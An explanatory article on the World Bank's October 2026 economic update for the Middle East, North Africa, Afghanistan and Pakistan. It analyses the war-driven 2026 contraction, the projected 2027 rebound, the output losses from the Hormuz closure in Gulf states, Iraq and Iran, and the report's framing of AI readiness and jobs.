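# The World Bank's October 2026 report on AI, jobs and growth in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan

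## The report and the region it covers

*From Divide to Opportunity: AI, Jobs, and Growth* is a World Bank report on the economies of the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan, a region the Bank abbreviates as MENAAP. The Bank is an international lender owned by its member governments. It finances development in poorer countries and publishes economic forecasts. It released the report on 6 October 2026, just over seven months into a war around the Persian Gulf.

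The report contains two largely separate analyses. The growth forecast, a fall of 2.1% in 2026 and growth of 7.8% in 2027 if the conflict ends, is based on war, oil and trade. The AI analysis covers what the technology could do for jobs and productivity in countries that differ enormously in their ability to use it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *World Bank warns Gulf economies face severe contraction amid regional war*, the World Bank attributes the rebound to three factors other than AI: a recovery in oil and gas production, the return of normal trade routes, and base effects, meaning the high growth rates that tend to follow an unusually bad year.

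### A twice-yearly series

The World Bank publishes an economic update for each of six world regions twice a year. The updates come out before the Spring and Annual Meetings that the Bank holds with the International Monetary Fund, according to its *Regional Economic Updates* (2026). Recent editions for the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan (MENAAP) pair an economic outlook with a study of one theme. The April 2026 edition, *Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan & Pakistan Economic Update* (2026), had a first chapter on the outlook and a second on industrial policy, which is government action to promote particular kinds of business. The theme in October 2025 was women's employment. The outlook appears every six months whatever the theme, which is one reason to be careful about reading the two halves as a single argument.

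AI was also the theme of the World Bank's October 2026 reports on four other regions. The Africa update was titled *Building AI-Readiness*, the one for East Asia and the Pacific *Riding the AI Wave*, and the one for Europe and Central Asia *Making AI Work*. South Asia's was *Adopting AI for Growth*, according to *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, a World Bank blog post of 13 October that compares the regions. The Bank's main annual study, *World Development Report 2026*, is also about AI. The choice of subject therefore probably came from the institution as a whole and had little to do with events in the Gulf. According to the blog post, however, few regions have a sharper divide in AI readiness than MENAAP.

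Roberta Gatti, the World Bank's chief economist for the region, discussed the new forecasts on the day of publication in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Easing of Hormuz Shock to Drive Saudi Growth to 7.9% in 2027* (2026). She was also the first of fourteen authors listed on the edition about women and jobs a year earlier (Gatti, Özden and colleagues, 2025).

### Twenty-one economies

The World Bank's April 2026 edition lists 21 economies in MENAAP: Afghanistan, Algeria, Bahrain, Djibouti, Egypt, Iran, Iraq, Jordan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Morocco, Oman, Pakistan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Tunisia, the United Arab Emirates, the West Bank and Gaza, and Yemen. Israel is not on the list, although some press accounts include it in the region.

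The World Bank counted Afghanistan and Pakistan in South Asia until 1 July 2025, when it moved them into the region it had called "Middle East and North Africa" (Sugawara 2026, in *Global Economic Prospects*, the Bank's worldwide forecast). One press account, Rehman's *WB shifts Pakistan to ‘Greater Middle East’ bloc*, wrongly dates the move to April 2026 and wrongly counts Israel as a member, but is more useful on the reasons for the change. The Bank called it "administrative and analytical", and Rehman adds that Pakistan depends heavily on the money its workers send home from the Gulf. Pakistan also shares several difficulties with its new group, including a fast-growing population, regional instability and a weak private sector. The move does not affect the terms on which Pakistan can borrow, since the Bank sets those by income, but it does change which countries economists compare Pakistan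 with.

The change in grouping also affects comparisons over time. Older statistics for "MENA" cover fewer countries. Pakistan is the most populous country in the new grouping, so any population-weighted average will have shifted in 2025 just because the grouping changed, regardless of events in the region.

The World Bank groups these economies by oil and income for its growth forecast, and by what each country can already do with AI for its AI analysis. allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026), an article from the Tunis newspaper La Presse, describes the AI groups.

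| Group | Used for | Economies |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) | Growth forecast | Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Developing oil exporters | Growth forecast | Lower- and middle-income sellers of oil, such as Algeria, Iran, Iraq and Libya |
| Developing oil importers | Growth forecast | Lower- and middle-income economies that buy more oil than they sell, such as Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan and Tunisia |
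| Would-be producers of AI | AI analysis | Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates |
| Technical talent with gaps in readiness | AI analysis | Egypt, Jordan, Morocco, Pakistan, Tunisia |
| Fragile and conflict-affected economies | AI analysis | Economies such as Afghanistan and Yemen |

The same five countries appear as typical oil importers and as the middle group for AI. But Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates form an AI group without the other four GCC members, so "the Gulf" in the forecast covers more countries than the region's AI producers. The fragile economies also belong to more than one oil group. The World Bank's June forecasts, *Global Economic Prospects* (2026), discuss Afghanistan, Lebanon, Syria, the West Bank and Gaza, and Yemen under that heading.

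### The war

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026 and spread around the Gulf within weeks. The World Bank reported that by late March the war had directly hit Iran, Iraq, Lebanon and the GCC states, and that Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan were increasingly exposed to its economic effects.

Most of the economic damage in the forecast comes from disrupted shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage between Iran and Oman that links the Persian Gulf to the open ocean. Before the war, oil equal to about 20% of world consumption passed through it, along with about 20% of the world's trade in liquefied natural gas (gas chilled into a liquid so that ships can carry it). Attackers struck several tankers near the strait in the first weeks of the war, and traffic almost stopped. Between 2 and 22 March, an average of five ships a day crossed, compared with 96 a day in the same weeks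 of 2025. When the World Bank published its October report, its forecasters still had to assume that the conflict would end.

### What the growth figures measure

Real GDP growth is the yearly change in the value of what an economy produces, with price changes removed. Removing them is important when a war disrupts oil supplies. A country that exports half as many barrels at twice the price earns the same revenue, but its real GDP reflects the lower output. The World Bank weights each economy by its size when it calculates regional growth, so Saudi Arabia counts for far more than Afghanistan, whose share of the region's population is larger than its share of output.

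The 7.8% growth forecast for 2027, which excludes Iran, assumes that the conflict ends during 2026. If the fighting continues into 2027, the forecast would be of little use for that year. Even if the assumption holds, part of the growth would be a base effect, meaning that it would be measured from a level lowered by the war. If an economy's output falls from 100 to 80 in a war year and then returns to 100, it grows by 25% in the recovery year but is no larger than it was before the war. The region could therefore grow quickly in 2027 and still only recover the output it had lost.

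The forecast may still include some AI-related investment. In January, before the war, Sugawara listed a "faster-than-expected expansion of technology-led investment" among the developments that could lift regional growth above the Bank's forecast. The phrase implies that the forecasters had already allowed for some technology investment, and data centres in the Gulf are an obvious candidate. But building a data centre adds to GDP in the same way as building a hotel or a port. That is different from a productivity gain, in which workers across the economy produce more by using AI, and none of the stated reasons for the 2027 rebound refers to such a gain.

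In its October update for East Asia, the World Bank does link AI to current growth. It says a worldwide surge in AI-related activity is raising output in countries that take part in AI supply chains, though even there the effect is clear in industry and harder to detect in the rest of the economy. The Bank attributes this growth to demand for what East Asian factories make, whereas its MENAAP analysis mostly concerns the effects of people using AI in their work.

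### Jobs before the war

The region had a jobs problem long before the strait closed. The World Bank's *Driving Job Creation in Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan, and Pakistan* (2026) projects that the working-age population will grow by 220 million over the next quarter-century. That 40% increase is the second largest the Bank projects for any region, and it averages nearly nine million people a year. Most of the additional people are children now or not yet born.

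The number of people looking for work will depend heavily on women. About one woman in five in the region belongs to the labour force, the lowest rate in the world, according to Fast Company Middle East's account of the October 2025 edition. The labour force includes people looking for a job as well as those who have one, so the share of women in work is lower still. The World Bank argued in that edition that higher participation could bring substantial economic gains, which is plausible, but only if employers create the jobs. In its April 2026 chapter on industrial policy, the World Bank named some problems that suggest why they might not. Those that policymakers can see for themselves include high unemployment, a private sector with little dynamism, too much reliance on oil and gas, and gaps between workers' skills and those firms need.

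This background limits what can be learned from estimates of how many jobs AI could automate or assist, because they cover only people who are already employed. Four women in five are outside the labour force, and AI could leave every existing job in place without bringing any of them into work. Such estimates also leave open whether firms that become more productive would hire more people, which is probably the more important question for this region.

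### The vocabulary of the AI analysis

In the World Bank's estimates, automation means that AI performs most of a job's tasks in place of the worker, as when a program handles a clerk's invoices from start to finish. Augmentation means that AI helps a worker produce more while the worker keeps the job's main tasks, as when a program drafts letters for the clerk to correct and send. The estimates concern the near term, according to allAfrica, but they describe potential effects and do not forecast how many people will lose a job or produce more by a given year. The Bank warns that the region is far from certain to realise the gains.

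Much of the gap between AI's potential and its results depends on AI readiness, meaning the electricity, internet connections, computing power, data, skills and institutions that a country needs to use AI. The World Bank holds that cloud services (computing that firms rent over the internet) have made powerful tools cheaper and easier to obtain, so the technology itself is no longer the main obstacle. Firms and governments often lack the means to use these tools well.

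"Small AI" is the World Bank's term for cheap, task-specific tools that run on basic devices and work despite weak connections and unreliable power. The report's examples include an app that diagnoses crop diseases for a farmer without an internet connection. The term also covers services delivered by text message or voice call. The World Bank argues that developing countries can benefit from AI without building large general-purpose models of their own. Small AI tools widen what people can do while governments build power stations and networks, but the World Bank does not present them as a substitute for that infrastructure. How much the tools can achieve in the meantime depends a great deal on the country.

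## The forecast of a 2.1% fall in 2026 and 7.8% growth in 2027

The World Bank published four forecasts during 2026 for the region's growth that year, and they do not all cover the same countries. The January forecast included Iran, but the April and June forecasts did not. In October the Bank seems to have included Iran in the 2026 figure but not the 2027 figure, so the 2.1% fall and 7.8% growth probably describe different groups of economies.

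| Forecast | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Iran | What the Bank assumed about the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 3.6% | 3.9% | Included | No war |
| April | 1.8% | – | Left out | A prolonged conflict was a risk, outside the main forecast |
| June | 1.6% | 5.0% | Left out | Disruption tapers off by the end of 2026 |
| October | −2.1% | 7.8% | Apparently included for 2026, left out for 2027 | The conflict ends in 2026 |

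### From 3.6% to −2.1%

The World Bank was fairly optimistic at the start of 2026. Its *Signs of improvement in the economic outlook for the Middle East* (2025), published in October, forecast growth of 3.3% for 2026. In January, its *Global Economic Prospects Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan* (2026) raised that forecast to 3.6% and projected 3.9% for 2027. The Bank expected oil exporters to sell more abroad and private investment to pick up, and it forecast 4.4% growth for the GCC. The first risk it listed was a return to armed conflict. The closest the January summary came to discussing AI was saying that growth could beat the forecast if technology raised productivity more than expected.

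The Bank published its first wartime forecast on 8 April, in the press release *Conflict hits MENAAP economies underscoring need for action to boost resilience* (2026). It expected growth excluding Iran to slow from 4.0% in 2025 to 1.8% in 2026. The Bank described this as 2.4 percentage points below its January projection, so the January figure without Iran must have been about 4.2%. Comparing 1.8% with the published 3.6% would understate the downgrade by a quarter. Most of the damage was in Iraq and the GCC, whose forecast fell from 4.4% to 1.3%.

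The June edition of the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan, and Pakistan* (2026) lowered the forecast excluding Iran slightly, to 1.6%. It gave the downgrade since January as 2.7 points, which implies a January forecast of 4.3%. The difference from 4.2% is probably due to rounding, although the June edition also gave no 2026 forecasts for Lebanon or Syria, so its coverage may have changed slightly. The forecast changed little because the Bank expected the worst disruptions to ease soon. In a press release on 11 June, the World Bank (2026) explained that its oil price projection, an average of $94 a barrel in 2026, assumed they would ease in July.

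That relief did not come in July. By October, Gulf oil production had recovered only a little from its collapse in March, and the Bank had cut its forecast for the GCC from weak growth to a 4.3% contraction. Its forecast for the region fell to −2.1%. Growth of 4.3% in the developing oil importers was far too small to offset the exporters' losses.

### Iran's place in the figures

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the −2.1% forecast includes Iran. EconoTimes' *World Bank forecasts regional contraction as conflict cuts oil output* (2026), an account of a talk by the Bank's regional chief economist, gives the downgrade since January as 5.7 points. This is exactly the difference between −2.1% and 3.6%, the January figure with Iran. A cut from 4.2% or 4.3% would have been over six points. The Bank also forecast in October that Iran's economy would shrink by 7.7% in 2026, so it had the figure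 it needed to include the country.

The Bank first dropped Iran in April, citing "exceptionally high uncertainty", and published no figures for the country beyond the fiscal year that ended on 20 March 2026, for which it estimated a 2.7% contraction. MEED's *World Bank slashes GCC growth forecast* says the decision has no recent precedent in the series. The June edition gave the same reason for leaving Iran out. By October most of 2026 had passed, which may be why the Bank felt able to estimate that year for Iran. It probably left Iran out of the 7.8% forecast for 2027 because of the same uncertainty, since including it would have required a view on how the war ends, how much of the country's industry survives and which sanctions remain.

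No published account of the October report gives a 2026 figure without Iran, but the Bank's own numbers are enough for a rough estimate. Regional growth is a weighted average of growth in Iran and growth everywhere else:

regional growth = (1 − w) × growth elsewhere + w × Iran's growth

In January the regional growth figure was 3.6%, the implied figure without Iran was 4.2%, and the forecast for Iran was −1.5%. These numbers are consistent if Iran accounts for about 10.5% of the region's output as the Bank measures it. Applying the same share to the October figures, −2.1% for the region and −7.7% for Iran, gives a fall of about 1.4% for the other economies.

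The estimate is imprecise because the January forecast for Iran covers a fiscal year that starts in March, and the Bank rounds its figures to one decimal place. Allowing for the rounding, the true number could be anywhere from about −1.2% to −1.6%. That is still clearly a smaller fall than 2.1%, and the estimate is the better figure to compare with the 7.8%. It also shows how sharply the Bank revised its 2026 forecast in October. On a consistent basis, the forecast dropped by 0.2 points between April and June and by about three points between June and October.

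### What would drive the rebound

The World Bank expects growth in 2027 to come from a recovery in oil and gas production, the return of normal trade routes, and base effects. Gulf oil production fell from about 26 million barrels a day to 16 million after the Strait of Hormuz closed. A return to 26 million would be an increase of more than 60% and would directly raise real GDP. The price of oil would probably fall at the same time, so governments' oil revenue could rise much less than GDP.

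How fast production returns depends on why it stopped. A field that shut down because tankers could not reach it can restart fairly soon after access is restored, but a gas plant hit by a missile needs repairs first. In its April release, the Bank mentioned both the closure of the strait and the destruction of energy infrastructure. Even in June, when it expected much smaller losses, the Bank forecast that in 2027 Kuwait's output would pass its 2025 level while Qatar's would still be slightly below its 2025 level.

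In its June edition, the World Bank described losses beyond oil across the oil exporters, in tourism, aviation, foreign investment and other services. Oil importers were paying more for energy and shipping, and receiving fewer tourists and less money from relatives working abroad. Reopening trade routes would reverse most of these effects. The Bank also expected inflation to ease and central banks in the importing countries to cut interest rates in response.

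Some of the Gulf's growth would come from reconstruction spending, which the Bank's June press release gives as one reason for the recovery. GDP includes the cost of building a new pumping station but doesn't subtract the value of the one the war destroyed, so a country's GDP can grow quickly while it replaces what it lost.

The growth forecast for 2027 might not bring many jobs. Oil and gas fields employ few people for the value they produce. In June the Bank said that job creation in the oil importers, where most of the region's workers live, would probably stay subdued through 2028 even as growth recovered. It blamed weak labour markets, rigidities in the economy and the small share of women in the labour force, which reopening the strait would not change.

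Base effects are a matter of arithmetic, and converting the forecasts from growth rates into levels of output shows how large they are.

### How much output the region would regain

If the region's output in 2025 is set at 100, a fall of 2.1% takes it to 97.9 in 2026, and growth of 7.8% then takes it to 105.5 in 2027. The region would produce about 5.5% more in 2027 than in 2025 if both rates had the same coverage. January's forecasts of 3.6% and 3.9% would take output to 107.6. The table adds the equivalent paths without Iran, using the estimates above.

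| Path of output (2025 = 100) | Coverage | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January forecast | With Iran | 103.6 | 107.6 |
| October forecast, as published | With Iran in 2026, without it in 2027 | 97.9 | 105.5 |
| January forecast, estimated | Without Iran | 104.2 | 108.7 |
| June forecast | Without Iran | 101.6 | 106.7 |
| October forecast, estimated | Without Iran | 98.6 | 106.3 |

On the consistent basis, output in 2027 would be about 6.3% above its 2025 level. The region would have closed most of the gap with the Bank's January forecast by then, but output would still be about 2% below it. The combined shortfall over 2026 and 2027 would equal about 8% of 2025 output. Growth would average 3.1% a year over the two years, compared with 4.0% in 2025. That average describes the period better than either headline figure.

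The Bank raised its growth forecast for 2027 from 5.0% in June to 7.8% in October, but the level of output it expected in 2027 hardly changed, slipping from 106.7 to 106.3. It had cut its growth forecast for 2026 by three percentage points, so reaching roughly the same level in 2027 required faster growth that year. Practically all of the increase from 5.0% to 7.8% is due to this base effect. If 2026 had gone as the Bank expected in January, growth of only about 2% would have been enough to reach the same level in 2027.

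These levels also look weaker after accounting for population growth. The Bank projects that the region's working-age population will grow by 40% over 25 years, or about 1.4% a year. At that rate, output per person of working age would be nearly 3% lower in 2026 than in 2025, and about 3.5% higher in 2027 than in 2025. The projection includes Iran and the output figures do not, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.

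The rebound would also be short. The Bank's June forecast put growth at 5.0% in 2027 and an average of 4.5% across 2027 and 2028. That implies growth of about 4.0% in 2028, the same rate as before the war.

### When the conflict has to end

According to The Jerusalem Post, the Bank's models show the rebound to 7.8% growth "if the conflict were to end this year", with no month specified. The June condition was that disruptions from the conflict would taper off by the end of the year. The difference matters because fighting could stop in late December with the strait still closed, damaged plants idle and insurers still charging war rates. That would meet the October condition as reported, but the disruption would continue into January 2027.

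The Bank's forecasts suggest that each month of disruption takes a little over half a percentage point off annual growth in 2026. In June it expected the worst disruption to last about five months, from March to July, and its 2026 forecast was 2.7 points below January's. In October it had to allow for disruption in most or all of the ten months from March to December, and the estimated figure without Iran was 5.6 points below January's.

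This rule is crude, because the June forecast allowed for some disruption after July and damage may build up in ways that a monthly average hides. By this rule, growth in 2027 would be about 6% instead of 7.8% if recovery began three months later than the Bank assumed, and about 4.5% if it began six months later. The region would still grow faster than in a normal year, which is another sign of how much the low base contributes, but its output in 2027 would be well below what the Bank expects.

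The Bank said in April that the risks to its forecast were mostly on the downside and warned that a longer war would worsen the effects of high food and energy prices, lost trade and displacement. In June it offered $50–60 billion in support through existing programmes and said it could raise this to $80–100 billion over 15 months if the conflict and its economic effects persisted.

### The IMF and private forecasters

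The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts a smaller fall of 1.3% in 2026 and slower growth of 6.6% in 2027, according to Gulf Times' *Middle East, North Africa and Pakistan GDP to contract 1.3% in 2026* (2026). Those rates would leave output in 2027 about 5.2% above its 2025 level, compared with 5.5% on the World Bank's published figures, so the two forecasts differ more on the size of the 2026 fall than on the level of output in 2027.

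The World Bank and the IMF disagree partly because they define the region and add up its economies differently. Both include Afghanistan and Pakistan, but the IMF has usually also counted Mauritania, Somalia and Sudan, which the World Bank places in sub-Saharan Africa. These three economies are small, so they cannot explain much of the gap.

The weights probably explain more. The World Bank adds up countries' output at market prices, using average US dollar values from 2010 to 2019. The IMF normally uses purchasing power parity, which adjusts for how much money buys in each country. Prices are low in Egypt and Pakistan, so this adjustment makes their economies count for more and the Gulf's for less. Oil importers are still growing in 2026 and have less lost output to recover in 2027, so giving them more weight produces a smaller fall and a smaller rebound, as in the IMF's figures. But Iran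 also counts for more, which would deepen the 2026 fall, so the weights are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

The IMF also kept forecasting Iran's economy after the World Bank had stopped, and by the middle of the year it had raised its projection for 2026, as Salaam Gateway's *MENA economies to shrink 0.5% this year, before sharp uptick in 2027* reports. The IMF's 2027 figure therefore probably includes Iran, which the World Bank's excludes.

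The IMF's conditions for a recovery are close to the World Bank's but not identical. Jihad Azour, who directs the IMF's Middle East and Central Asia Department, said the region would rebound strongly in 2027 provided that the conflict eases and trade gradually returns to normal, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IMF Says 2027 Recovery in Middle East Hinges on Easing Conflict* (2026). The conflict could ease without ending, and a gradual return to normal trade would put some of the recovery later in the year. Both would tend to make growth in 2027 lower than under the World Bank's conditions.

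The IMF revised its forecasts in the same direction as the World Bank. In April it cut its 2026 growth forecast for the Middle East and North Africa, without Afghanistan and Pakistan, by 2.8 points to 1.1%. It expected 4.8% growth in 2027, assuming that energy production and transport would return to normal within months, as GDN Online reported. By the middle of the year it had lowered the 2026 forecast to −0.5%. In October it forecast −1.3% for the group that includes Afghanistan and Pakistan. The figure without them was probably lower still, since Pakistan was still growing. Meanwhile, the IMF had raised its forecast for 2027. It now expects the United Arab Emirates to grow by 7.7% that year, 2.4 points more than it forecast in April, according to Xinhua's *IMF highlights AI-driven growth potential in Middle East, Central Asia* (2026).

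Both institutions spent the year cutting their forecasts for 2026 and raising their forecasts for 2027. Their agreement is weaker support for the forecasts than it might seem, because both relied on much the same assumption, that normal conditions were some months away. Both had to postpone that date, and if the assumption is wrong again, both forecasts will be wrong.

Private forecasters disagree more, with estimates from roughly 30 to 40 of them varying widely, according to EconoTimes, which gives no figures for the range. Much of the spread probably reflects different guesses about the war. Two forecasters with identical models would reach very different numbers for 2027 if one expected the strait to reopen in December and the other expected it to stay shut until the summer. Separate forecasts for different reopening dates would be more useful to a finance ministry than any single figure.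 The World Bank did something similar in June, when it calculated that global growth could fall to 1.3% instead of 2.5% if energy disruptions were worse than it assumed and caused serious financial stress.

### Whether the assumption still holds

The record of the war gives some reason for caution, because early pauses in the fighting were not enough to restore normal shipping. President Donald Trump announced a two-week ceasefire on 7 April, the evening before the World Bank published its first wartime forecast, and Iran's foreign minister promised ships safe passage through the strait, according to Dawn's *World Bank cuts Middle East growth forecast after energy sector turmoil*. Two months later, the Bank wrote that ceasefire agreements had "at times eased fears of further escalation", but it still described limited ship traffic and disrupted oil and gas production.

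The region was not at peace when the October report appeared. That day, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, citing the Saudi civil aviation authority, that attacks on the airports of Jazan and Najran, near the border with Yemen, had injured three people. On 22 October the IMF was still treating an easing of the conflict as a future event. In the talk that the World Bank published on 5 November, its regional chief economist said Gulf oil production had made only a limited recovery since the strait closed.

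On this evidence, the assumption already looked doubtful by early November, with eight weeks of the year left, and by early December fewer than four remained. A settlement before the new year would meet the Bank's condition, but shipping companies, insurers and oil producers would need time to respond, and they had not returned to normal within two months of the April ceasefire. If the strait reopens in the first half of 2027, growth that year is still likely to be high by ordinary standards because 2026 was so poor. Reaching the full 7.8% would require production and trade to recover early in the year, which seems optimistic.

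## The Gulf states, Iraq and Iran: how the closure of Hormuz cut output

The region's economy is shrinking in 2026 because output is falling in countries that normally profit from high oil prices. The World Bank expects the GCC economy to contract by 4.3% overall. Gulam (2026), in *World Bank raises Oman’s 2026 GDP growth forecast to 3.1%*, reports that the Bank expects Oman's economy to grow but Qatar's to contract by 20.9%, which would be Qatar's worst result in more than five decades. Kuwait's expected contraction of 14.6% would be its steepest in more than three decades.

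The table compares the Bank's October forecasts for 2026 with the IMF's. The IMF's figure for the GCC comes from Nagraj's *IMF forecasts 4.8% Gulf economic contraction in 2026* (2026), and its country figures come from EconoTimes' *IMF Forecasts Double-Digit 2026 GDP Contractions in Four Oil Exporters* (2026).

| Economy | World Bank, 2026 | IMF, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GCC | −4.3% | −4.8% |
| Qatar | −20.9% | −15.6% |
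| Kuwait | −14.6% | −16.7% |
| Iraq | −12.4% | −16.0% |
| Iran | −7.7% | −7.6% |
| Saudi Arabia | −2.0% | −3.3% |
| United Arab Emirates | −1.6% | −3.9% |
| Bahrain | A contraction | −11.3% |
| Oman | 3.1% | – |

The World Bank and the IMF disagree about whether Qatar or Kuwait will do worst, but both expect Qatar, Kuwait, Iraq and Bahrain to lose more than 10% of their output. They expect losses of less than 4% in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which can export oil without using the Strait of Hormuz. Both institutions underestimated the damage in April, when the Bank expected Qatar to shrink by 5.7% and Kuwait by 6.4% (Cabral, 2026, *World Bank expects Middle East economic growth to slow*), and the IMF expected Kuwait to shrink by only 0.6%.

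### Why high prices did not help

An oil company that cannot load tankers first fills its storage tanks. GDP holds up at this stage, because statisticians count oil as output when it leaves the ground, even if it is unsold. But the tanks fill quickly. At 10 million barrels a day, 100 million barrels of empty storage would last ten days. The company then has to shut wells, and GDP falls with production.

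Gulf oil production fell 38%, from about 26 million barrels a day to 16 million. Bousso, in *Gulf exporters' quest to bypass Hormuz will reshape the region*, writes that exporters had to shut down around 11 million barrels a day of production and that several refineries and liquefied natural gas plants also closed. A production shortfall of 10 million barrels a day adds up to about 300 million barrels a month.

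A higher price cannot make up for this in real GDP. It could have protected export revenue, but an exporter that sells 38% less oil needs a price 63% higher to earn the same amount. Brent crude, the international benchmark, cost roughly $72 a barrel before the war, so it would have had to average about $117. The Bank's June projection for 2026 was $94. Gulf exporters would have needed even more than $117, because they use some of their oil at home and their exports therefore fell by a larger percentage than their production.

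*Global Monthly*, a World Bank bulletin (Albert, Selcuk and colleagues, 2026), reports that Brent was back at $72 by the end of June because traders expected shipping through the strait to recover. It briefly rose above $100 in July when tensions returned. Gulf production had recovered little by then, so for some weeks exporters probably had much less oil to sell without getting a higher price for it.

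Prices might have risen further if the rest of the world had not adjusted so well. Brazil, Kazakhstan, Venezuela and the United States kept exporting, and importers drew on their stocks. Global demand also fell by an estimated 5.8 million barrels a day, according to The Jerusalem Post. EconoTimes reports that the Bank lowered its forecast for global growth by only 0.1 percentage points, to 2.5%. The adjustment helped importers but left the Gulf's exporters with most of the loss and little compensation from higher prices.

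Gas producers outside the Gulf had a better year. European gas prices rose by about 50% in July, partly because Europe needed to refill its stores. Qatar, normally one of the world's largest exporters of liquefied natural gas, could not benefit because its monthly gas production between March and July averaged about 67% less than in the same months of 2025. Prices would have had to triple to keep its gas revenue steady.

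A rough calculation suggests that lost gas production could explain nearly all of the 20.9% fall in GDP that the Bank forecasts for Qatar. If production stayed 67% below normal from March to December, it would be about 56% lower over the whole year. That alone would reduce GDP by 20.9% if the industry made up about 37% of the economy, which is close to the usual share of oil and gas in Qatar.

Elsewhere in the Gulf, services matter more. Euronews' *Why higher oil prices are not saving Gulf economies* (2026) describes energy exports and aviation as two mainstays of Gulf business, and the war has hit both. The Bank also expects losses in tourism and logistics. Albert and colleagues report that company surveys in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still showed weaker business activity in June than before the war.

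### Pipelines and ports outside the strait

Saudi Arabia's East-West Pipeline carries crude from oilfields near the Gulf to ports on the Red Sea. The United Arab Emirates has a shorter pipeline to Fujairah, a port on its eastern coast, beyond the strait. Together, pipelines in the two countries brought an extra 2.8 million barrels a day to world markets during the disruption.

About 20 million barrels of oil a day passed through Hormuz before the war, and the extra pipeline flow replaced only about a seventh of that. But the benefit went to just two producers, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and is probably the main reason the Bank expects contractions of only 2.0% and 1.6% there, respectively. The Bank also cites other reasons, including more varied economies and government support. The United Arab Emirates also had more freedom to change its production because it had left OPEC,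 the group of oil exporters that sets output limits for its members.

In January the Bank expected the GCC as a whole to grow by 4.4%, so even the two large economies with pipelines have probably lost several percentage points of growth.

Oman best indicates how an exporter with open access to the sea might have fared in 2026. Its main ports lie outside the strait, so it could increase production while prices were high. The Bank raised its 2026 growth forecast for Oman by 0.7 percentage points between April and October, to 3.1%, and expects a budget surplus of 4.1% of GDP. The Jerusalem Post overlooks Oman when it calls Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates the least affected members of the GCC.

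Qatar and Kuwait have no coast outside the Gulf. The Bank attributes their losses to damaged energy infrastructure and the lack of other export routes. Qatar's position is particularly difficult because oil pipelines can't carry gas. It exports most of its gas as a liquid, so to avoid the strait it would need a long gas pipeline and new liquefaction plants at the other end.

The Bank expects Bahrain's more diversified economy to limit its downturn, but the IMF's forecast of an 11.3% fall suggests that the protection is modest. Refining, tourism and business services have been disrupted, and the government has little money to spend on support.

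### Iraq and Iran

Iraq and Iran have each been producing oil at 55% to 70% of their estimated capacity. Iraq's economy depends more on oil than Iran's does, and most of its exports normally leave from terminals near Basra, at the head of the Gulf. The Bank forecasts that Iraq's economy will contract by 12.4%, which is closer to its forecast for Kuwait than to its forecast for Saudi Arabia, a much larger producer with a pipeline to the Red Sea.

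The Bank expects Iran to shrink by less than Iraq, even though Iran is the country under attack. Iran has a large domestic economy outside oil, including manufacturing and farming, and years of sanctions had already restricted its exports. The forecast 7.7% fall follows an estimated 2.7% contraction in the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. The Bank usually reports Iranian figures by fiscal year. If the new forecast covers the following fiscal year, Iran's output would fall by about 10% over the two years.

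The damage to Iranian households is more visible in inflation, which rose from around 32% in mid-2024 to 89% in August 2026, according to the Bank. At 89%, a worker whose pay did not change for a year could buy only 53% as much at the end of it. The war is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because inflation was already high nearly two years before the fighting began. The two figures also do not show how much of the rise came after February 2026.

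### Food prices in the Gulf

Prices in the Gulf have risen far less overall, but the closure of the strait has made food more expensive. The GCC states import most of their food, and the ships that bring it face the same obstacles as departing tankers. Gulam reports that average food inflation across the region's economies rose from close to zero in January to around 6% in July.

| Economy | Food inflation | Overall inflation |
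|---|---|---|
| Qatar, June 2026 | Over 12% | About 2% |
| Bahrain | Over 7% | About 3% |
| Oman | Over 7% | About 3% |

The World Bank considers these gaps between food inflation and overall inflation consistent with disrupted food supplies and trade routes, including a sharp fall in agricultural shipments through Hormuz. Freight and insurance costs have also risen. The size of Qatar's gap suggests that other prices there have hardly moved. If food made up 15% of household spending, a 12% rise in food prices would add 1.8 percentage points to inflation, nearly all of the country's overall rate. Low-paid workers spend a larger share of their income on food, so the overall rate understates the rise in their cost of living.

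Oman's place in the table is surprising, since its ports are open. Access to the open sea protected its exports much better than its food prices. Higher freight and insurance rates affect the whole area, and some of Oman's imported food may normally arrive through ports inside the Gulf.

### How much growth recovery requires

Qatar's forecast is an extreme case of the base effect. If its output was 100 in 2025, a 20.9% fall takes it to 79.1, and it must then grow 26.4% to return to 100. The table shows the same calculation for other forecasts.

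| Economy | Forecaster | Growth needed in 2027 to regain 2025 output | Growth forecast for 2027 | Output in 2027 (2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | World Bank | 26.4% | 26.7% | 100.2 |
| Kuwait | World Bank | 17.1% | 22.0% | 104.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | World Bank | 2.0% | 7.9% | 105.7 |
| GCC | World Bank | 4.5% | 10.3% | 105.6 |
| Qatar | IMF | 18.5% | 18.8% | 100.3 |
| Kuwait | IMF | 20.0% | 17.1% | 97.5 |
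| Iraq | IMF | 19.0% | 19.0% | 100.0 |
| Bahrain | IMF | 12.7% | 13.9% | 101.0 |

Qatar has the highest growth forecast, at 26.7%, but that would leave its economy almost exactly the same size as in 2025, with two years of normal growth lost. Saudi Arabia's forecast is lower, at 7.9%, but would take output nearly 6% above the 2025 level. Growth would average a moderate 2.8% a year over the two years. For the GCC as a whole, output in 2027 would be only about 1% higher than the Bank had forecast in January for 2026.

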